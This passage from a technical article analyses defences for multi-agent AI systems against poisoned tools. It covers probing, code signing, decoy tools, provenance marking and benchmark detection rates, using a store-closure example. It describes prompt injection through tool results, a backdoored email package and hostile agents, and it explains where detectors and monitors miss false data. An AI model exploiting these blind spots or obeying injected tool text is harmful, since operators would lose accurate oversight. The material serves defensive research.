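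All 20 remaining false results came from two tools whose probes missed the change. One calculates the determinant of a stored matrix. The probes named matrices that nobody had created, so the genuine tool and the impostor both returned the message that the matrix didn't exist. The other tool converts batches of units. ProbeID could generate only seven different probes for it, and none used a conversion that the impostor got wrong. Repeating the same probes wouldn't have helped in either case.

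When an impostor is wrong on some of the questions that probes can reach, the number of probes does matter. If it gives the right reply to a fraction *ρ* of them, then *m* random probes catch it with probability

*1 − ρᵐ*

With 32 probes, the chance of detecting an impostor that is wrong one time in ten is 97%. An impostor that is wrong one time in a thousand would escape 512 probes about 60% of the time. These figures assume that the impostor can't recognise a probe. If an attacker learns the questions, the tool can answer those correctly and falsify the rest.

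Probing can take minutes per decision with a slow remote tool. In the run with genuine tools, ProbeID made about 502 extra calls for each decision. Recording the original replies took another 76,174 calls. A simpler rule that counted any difference in a reply as a mismatch did nearly as well with at most 32 probes per decision, leaving 22 false results in eight tasks. It used 8,412 probe calls in total, compared with 126,428 for the full version. This rule suits tools that always give the same reply, such as calculators, better than tools whose replies vary.

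The agents' task success score was 100% with and without the impostors, and with and without ProbeID. An operator who relied on that score would have missed both the harm from the impostors and the benefit of ProbeID.

The retail chain could test its database by asking for revenues from past years that auditors have confirmed. If the fault swaps the stores' labels for every year, one question about a year in which their revenues differed will expose it. Comparing the database with its own past figures would fail, but this check works because the auditors' figures come from elsewhere. If the fault affects only last year's figures, questions about earlier years won't reveal it.

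The stored replies must also be correct. ProbeID takes them from the tool itself, so if someone had already swapped the labels when the operator admitted the database, the swapped figures would become the standard, and the database would fail the test once it was corrected.

A tool's replies can also change when the tool hasn't been compromised. Chen and colleagues repeated their probes on 59 tools from 16 public servers over eleven weeks, and the replies from seven tools changed by more than their usual variation. Three of the seven provided weather information, which is expected to change. The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of the seven. An operator who probes a live database should therefore ask about facts that no longer change, such as figures for a closed financial year, and use only queries that don't alter the data.

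### Vetting and signing the function library

An operator can examine a tool's code before letting agents use it, instead of testing the tool's replies. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested code scanners, including conventional malware scanners and scanners built for agent tools. The scanners missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. Flagging code whenever any one scanner raised an alarm caught more malicious tools, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless code collections.

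A tool that returns false answers is probably harder for these scanners to detect than the malicious tools in MalTool, which stole data, deleted files, overloaded processors or did similar damage. Such behaviour can leave recognisable commands in the code. A revenue function that reads two columns in the wrong order looks like any other revenue function, and a scanner would need information about what the columns mean to detect the error. If the function is correct but the database is wrong, the code contains no fault. If the tool runs on another company's server, the operator may not have the code to scan.

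Restricting what a tool can do has a similar limit. Qu and colleagues define tool integrity as keeping each component to its declared interface and documented behaviour, without hidden side effects. Enforcing this could stop a revenue tool from reading passwords or contacting an unknown server. But it would not stop the tool from accurately returning what the faulty database contains, because doing so involves no hidden side effects.

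Vetting also goes out of date. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes an email package for agents, postmark-mcp, that behaved correctly for fifteen releases. An operator who carefully vetted any of these would have found nothing wrong. Then someone added a line that copied every outgoing email to an attacker, and the package reached hundreds of organisations before its removal.

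Digital signatures can detect changes made after vetting. The signer uses a private key to compute a code from a file or message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code against that file or message. If even one character has changed, the check fails. An operator can sign each function in the library after vetting it, and a tool can sign each result it returns. The harness should check the signatures, since a language model can't reliably do the arithmetic.

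The table shows what the two kinds of signature would reveal about the swapped labels.

| Where the swap happens | Signature on the result | Signature on the tool's code |
|---|---|---|
| Between the tool and the agent | Fails | Passes |
| In the tool's code, after vetting | Passes | Fails |
| In the tool's code, before vetting | Passes | Passes |
| In the database | Passes | Passes |

A signed result would expose the proxy in Tao and Yin's experiments, because the proxy edits the result after the tool has sent it. In the store example, though, the database tool itself returns 300,000 for store B and signs that figure with its own key, so the signature is valid. The signature proves that the holder of the key signed this exact message, but it doesn't show whether the figure is true. An agent that treats signed results as correct will be more confident in the wrong closure.

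The same applies to code. If Long and Li's attacker changed a function after the operator had signed it, a signature check would detect the change, but not if the poisoned function was already in the library when the operator signed it. In the email example, if whoever added the malicious line also held the publisher's key, the sixteenth release would have a valid signature, just like the first fifteen.

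A tool can return different results even when its code is unchanged. In the eleven-week study, all seven tools that changed kept the same version numbers throughout. Three changed after a reinstallation brought in a different version of another program they depended on. One documentation tool's replies drifted until they no longer resembled the originals, probably because the online service it queries changed. A signature on that tool's code would have remained valid the whole time.

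### Decoys and the misinformed agent

*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) checks the agent's actions for signs of compromise and doesn't examine the tools. It adds fake tools that no legitimate task requires, such as exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server, to the agent's list. It also plants fake passwords and other credentials, and raises an alarm if one appears in a tool call. It then compares the values in each call with lists of approved values, such as known bank accounts.

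The tests used hidden instructions in tool results. AgentShield caught 117 of the 129 attacks that GPT-4o-mini followed and all 125 that GPT-5-mini followed. Elsewhere, Rassul and Rashid report that no attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded in a test of the same size without a defence, so the two counts are probably based on different definitions of success. AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 runs of ordinary tasks with GPT-4o-mini and added less than 50 milliseconds to each tool call.

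Decoys work because a hijacked agent pursues a goal that an honest agent doesn't. The misinformed analyst touches no decoy because its goal is to close the weaker store, and it has no use for stolen data or a fake administrator's console. It calls the ordinary tool for closing a store and enters B, which is on the approved list.

Decoys raise few false alarms, but they also miss most misinformed agents. A misinformed agent behaves like an honest agent that has read the same figures, so it will rarely touch a decoy that honest agents never touch.

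The approved lists are a partial exception, because they contain information that the tool didn't supply. Suppose a poisoned tool returns an attacker's bank account as a supplier's account, and an agent tries to pay it. If the operator compiled the list of suppliers' accounts separately, AgentShield will flag the payment, even though the agent is only misinformed. But a list of valid stores can't expose the swap, because both stores belong to the chain.

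### Keeping unverified data away from important actions

An operator who can't tell whether a result is false can still prevent it from causing an irreversible action. This requires the system to record where each value came from (its provenance) and what it has influenced.

Qu and colleagues define data-flow integrity, which requires data to move between tools only in permitted ways. Their system marks sensitive data when an agent reads it, and the mark stays with the data through later calls, even across sessions. If an agent reads a password while fixing a program and then tries to include it in an email, the system detects the mark and blocks the email. A check on whether the action fits the task could miss this leak, because the agent may have had a good reason to send an email.

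This rule controls where secrets may go, but the misinformed analyst isn't leaking anything. The chain needs a similar rule that marks data that may be false and controls which actions it may influence. FIDES, a system that Rassul and Rashid describe, does this by labelling data as trusted or untrusted and keeping untrusted data from influencing actions.

In the store example, the harness would mark both revenue figures as unverified when they arrive from the database. Anything that depends on an unverified value receives the same mark:

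*verified(output) = verified(input 1) and verified(input 2) and …*

The analyst's recommendation and the reviewer's approval are therefore both unverified. When an agent tries to close store B, the harness holds the request until someone confirms the revenues against bank deposits or till receipts. The system hasn't detected the swap, but the delay gives the person checking the deposits a chance to find it.

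The harness has to keep these marks outside the models' own text, because models can drop or ignore the word "unverified", as some did in Hu's experiments on permission.

The marks have to cover choices as well as copied values. The request to close a store contains only the name "B". If that name came from the user's own list of stores, a system that traced only the name would find a trusted source and allow the closure. The system also has to record that the analyst chose B because of two unverified figures. This is difficult with a language model, since any text in its context might have influenced its answer. The cautious solution is to mark everything the model writes after it reads an unverified result, but the marks can then quickly cover most of its work.

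Provenance systems that defend against hijacking can make agents less useful. According to Rassul and Rashid, CaMeL reduces task completion from 84% to 77%, and FIDES requires developers to rewrite the part of the agent that plans its actions. Checking every important figure against a second source would take extra time, and some figures have no second source.

The chain can limit the delay by applying the rule only to actions that are hard to undo. An agent could immediately draft a report from unverified revenues, with the mark attached, but a request to close a store would wait. Someone still has to decide which sources count as verified. If the chain exempts its own database because it is the official record, the harness will accept the swapped figures and close store B without delay.

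## What a reported detection rate shows

A detection rate is the share of a test's compromised cases that raise an alarm, so it depends on which cases the researchers included. A detector might catch 95% of lying agents in a test that contains no other kind of compromise. That figure wouldn't show whether the detector can catch a database that swaps two labels.

### What the test sets contain

Even a broad test set can leave this case out. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 300 attacks on multi-agent systems, 50 of each of six types, across five fields including finance and healthcare. Each system has four agents with different roles and tools.

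In 100 of the attacks, the attacker adds text to the user's request, either a harmful instruction or a false claim that someone in authority has approved a harmful action. In another 50, the harmful instruction is in a tool result. In the other 150, the researchers change the instructions of one or more agents so that the agents give false or nonsensical answers, work together towards a harmful goal, or contradict each other.

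None of the six types involves a tool returning a false result that contains no instruction. The closest is an agent that returns falsified results, because it misinforms the agents that rely on it. But those results come from a hostile agent, so a detector could succeed by recognising that agent's behaviour. Kavathekar and colleagues expect such an agent to be easier to detect than a persuasive one.

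The scoring would also miss many misinformed agents, because it counts a prompt injection as successful when an agent calls a particular harmful tool. One of these tools, poison_gathered_data, only returns a message in the paper's example saying that the news data has been poisoned. The call counts as a success whatever the other agents then do with the news. An agent that believed a false news report and published it with the ordinary tools would not have called a harmful tool.

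Kavathekar and colleagues tested no defences in TAMAS, so it provides no detection rates. Anyone who used it to test a detector would have to decide whether to count all attempted attacks or only successful ones. For example, with GPT-4o and a lead agent that assigned the work, 4 of the 50 instructions planted in tool results succeeded. A detector that flagged just those four runs would have caught 100% of successful attacks but 8% of attempts.

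The table compares TAMAS with the tests of four detectors.

| Test set | Hostile agents | Planted instructions | False data without instructions | Could other agents know the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMAS | Yes | Yes | Only from a hostile agent | Often not, because roles and tools differ |
| ReAgent | Yes, with backdoors | No | No | There are no other agents |
| AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo | No | Yes | No | There are no other agents |
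| G-Safeguard | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a request to persuade others | Often, from general knowledge |
| XG-Guard | Yes | Yes | Yes, from PoisonRAG | Often, from general knowledge |

INFA-Guard and SAIGuard also use PoisonRAG passages, and POIROT's false robot report conflicts with the child's record. In the store example, no other agent or document has information that would show the figures are false.

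An attack's name and definition can leave out part of what the test contains. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious agents from their internal activations, defines *tool output manipulation* as injecting false information that looks like a legitimate tool response. But its example, a search through a user's notes, contains instructions that hijack the agent. So does G-Safeguard's tool attack, in which Wang and colleagues also tell the agent reading the altered result that it is "an attacker agent in the system". An agent that was not told this and obeyed the instructions by mistake might write quite different messages.

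A detector can also score well by recognising how the researchers set up the test. *PropGuard* (2026), another defence for multi-agent systems, uses a language model to decide whether an agent is compromised. Its prompt tells the model to compare the agents' memories and treat agents with extra passages as likely poisoned if the others received only the question. This is sensible when the researchers gave extra passages only to the agents under attack. In the retail chain, though, the query agent's job is to fetch information that the others lack, so the same rule would make it a suspect even when the database was working. If every agent queried the faulty database, none would have extra information and the rule would flag none of them.

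### From a detection rate to real alarms

Suppose a detector catches 95% of hostile and hijacked agents and has a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags misinformed agents only as often as clean ones, so it catches 5% of them by accident. If 40% of compromised runs involve a misinformed agent, its overall detection rate is

*0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59*

or 59%. The detector hasn't changed, only the mixture of cases. If misinformed agents made up 10% of compromises, it would catch 86%, and if they made up 80%, it would catch 23%.

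The number of false alarms depends on how common compromises are. The table shows what the operator could expect from 100,000 runs if one run in a thousand is compromised.

| Type of run | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile or hijacked agent | 60 | 57 |
| Misinformed agent | 40 | 2 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,054 |

Only 59 of the 5,054 alarms, about 1.2%, come from compromised runs. An operator who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need about 840 hours to find those 59. If half of the runs in a test set were compromised, all by hostile or hijacked agents, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

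These alarms would also mislead the operator about which threats are common. Misinformed agents account for 40% of all compromises, but only 2 of the 59 that the detector flagged, or about 3%. They account for 38 of the 41 that it missed. An operator who used past alarms to plan defences would probably focus almost entirely on hostile and hijacked agents.

Reducing false alarms would help the operator but would not help detect misinformed agents. If the detector still caught 57 of the 60 hostile and hijacked agents, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.06% for half of the alarms to be correct. At that rate, the detector would almost never flag a misinformed agent, even by accident.

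All of these inputs are invented. Operators are unlikely to know the true share of misinformed agents, because many of those cases look like successful runs. Reporting a separate detection rate for each kind of compromise is therefore more useful than reporting an average, since operators can apply the separate rates to whatever mixture they expect.

Papers also report figures that look like detection rates but measure something else. Wang and colleagues report that G-Safeguard's "recognition accuracy" was above 75% in most of the PoisonRAG tests. If this is the share of agents that G-Safeguard labelled correctly, it counts both the attackers it caught and the honest agents it didn't flag. In a group of eight agents with three attackers, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 62.5% accurate but have a detection rate of zero.

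### A test that would measure the blind spot

A direct test would run each task twice with the same agents and question, once with a true tool result and once with a false one, as in ToxicBench. The false result would contain no instructions, and nobody would ask the agent that received it to deceive or persuade the others. The researchers would have to reset the system between runs. Otherwise, if the agents closed store B in the first run, the second would begin with only one store open.

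The false results should look like true ones. The true figures should put store A ahead in half of the tasks and store B ahead in the other half, by similar amounts. Otherwise a detector could do well by flagging the less common order. The reported result should be the difference between the alarm rates in poisoned and clean runs.

Before running any agents, researchers could confirm that each false result changes the task's conclusion. Tao and Yin did this for ToxicBench by making fixed tool calls for all 131 tasks. In 119, the altered result clearly changed the conclusion. If a false result leads to the same recommendation as the true one, the task can't show whether a detector would have prevented harm.

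The test needs at least two arrangements of agents. In the specialist arrangement, only the query agent can use the database, and the others depend on what it tells them. In the shared-source arrangement, every agent can query the database, but all receive the same swapped labels. A useful third arrangement would let one agent also read the bank deposits. If a detector caught the swap only when that agent was present, the outside evidence would explain its success. If it still missed the swap with that agent present, a lack of evidence would not be the only problem.

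Some agents will answer without calling the altered tool, so they never receive the false result. Suppose researchers prepare 100 poisoned runs, the false result reaches an agent in 80 of them, and the detector raises an alarm in 20 of those 80. Its detection rate for false data is 20 out of 80, or 25%. The calculation leaves out the runs in which no agent received the false result, because they contained nothing false to detect. The false alarm rate should come from the clean versions of the same 80 tasks.

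However, leaving out the unaffected runs makes agents harder to compare. Tao and Yin warn that agents differ in how often they call tools that the proxy can alter, so the agents' rates are based on different sets of cases. Tasks that agents can't complete without the tool, such as questions about invented stores, would reduce this problem.

A detector should be scored separately on whether it detects a problem and whether it identifies the source. Suppose a database supplies false data in 100 runs, and the detector raises an alarm in 60 of them, naming the analyst in 45 and the database in 15. Its detection rate is 60%, but it identifies the source in only 15% of the runs. If it also raised alarms in 55 of the 100 matching clean runs, even the 60% would be very little evidence that it can detect false data.

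Another version of the test could check whether the detector distinguishes the possible sources. The database would return true figures, but the query agent would have instructions to swap the labels before passing them on, so the analyst would receive the same message as before. A detector that always blamed the query agent would be right in this version and wrong when the database was at fault, so both versions are needed to show that it always gives the same answer.

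Such a test would need about 435 runs of each version to tell a 10% detection rate from a 5% false alarm rate. This is a standard calculation that assumes independent runs and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. Ten trials, as in POIROT's robot test, would be far too few. Even a detector with a true detection rate of 25% would have about a 6% chance of raising no alarm in ten trials.

People should also check a sample of the scores. Kavathekar and colleagues compared their automatic scoring with human labels using F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false positives. F1 was 100% for prompt injection, where a program can look for a harmful tool call, but 80% for agents that gave false or nonsensical answers and 75% for agents that contradicted each other. Scoring false data also requires a judgment about content, so errors are likely there too. Such scoring can still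 be accurate, as ToxicBench's scorer agreed with human annotators on task success in 96% of 200 runs.

### The nearest published test

No published study of a multi-agent system appears to combine all of these features, though one may exist. The closest seems to be *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026), which measures how far harm spreads from one part of a system to the rest. It uses seven specialist agents that handle simulated bank transfers and investments. Every attacked run has a matching clean run that starts from the same database, and a hidden log records each change the researchers make.

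One group of tests covers what Rahman and colleagues call shared-context failure, in which nominally benign agents read the same biased evidence or shared memory and make similar mistakes. A guard called IntegrityGuard caught 91% of these attacks on average, which could look like strong evidence against the blind spot.

However, IntegrityGuard flags an agent for doing one of three things: acting on the wrong account or customer, contradicting its own tool results in its final answer, or obeying an injected instruction. An agent that accurately reports a false result does none of these. The high rate therefore suggests that most of the attacks left a contradiction or other sign of tampering in the agents' records. In an example from the paper, the database correctly gives a customer's risk as medium, but the risk agent reports it as low.

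The guard's alarm also points to an agent, whose answer it replaces with a blocking message, and not to a faulty source.

IntegrityGuard also made the system much worse at handling ordinary requests. In the shared-context tests, the system handled 67% of them properly with the guard and 97% without any defence. Half of the requests in each test triggered an attack. If all the failures on ordinary requests were false alarms, about 74% of the guard's alarms in the test would have been correct. With one attack in a thousand requests, only about 0.3% of its alarms would be correct.

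Rahman and colleagues exclude malicious tools from their study, but their software can alter a tool's result, so they could use it to run a version of the missing test. The customer database would return "low" instead of "medium" to every agent that queried it, while the agents' instructions stayed the same. The risk agent would then report exactly what it had read, and the researchers could count how often the guard raised an alarm and check whether anything in the alarm pointed to the database.
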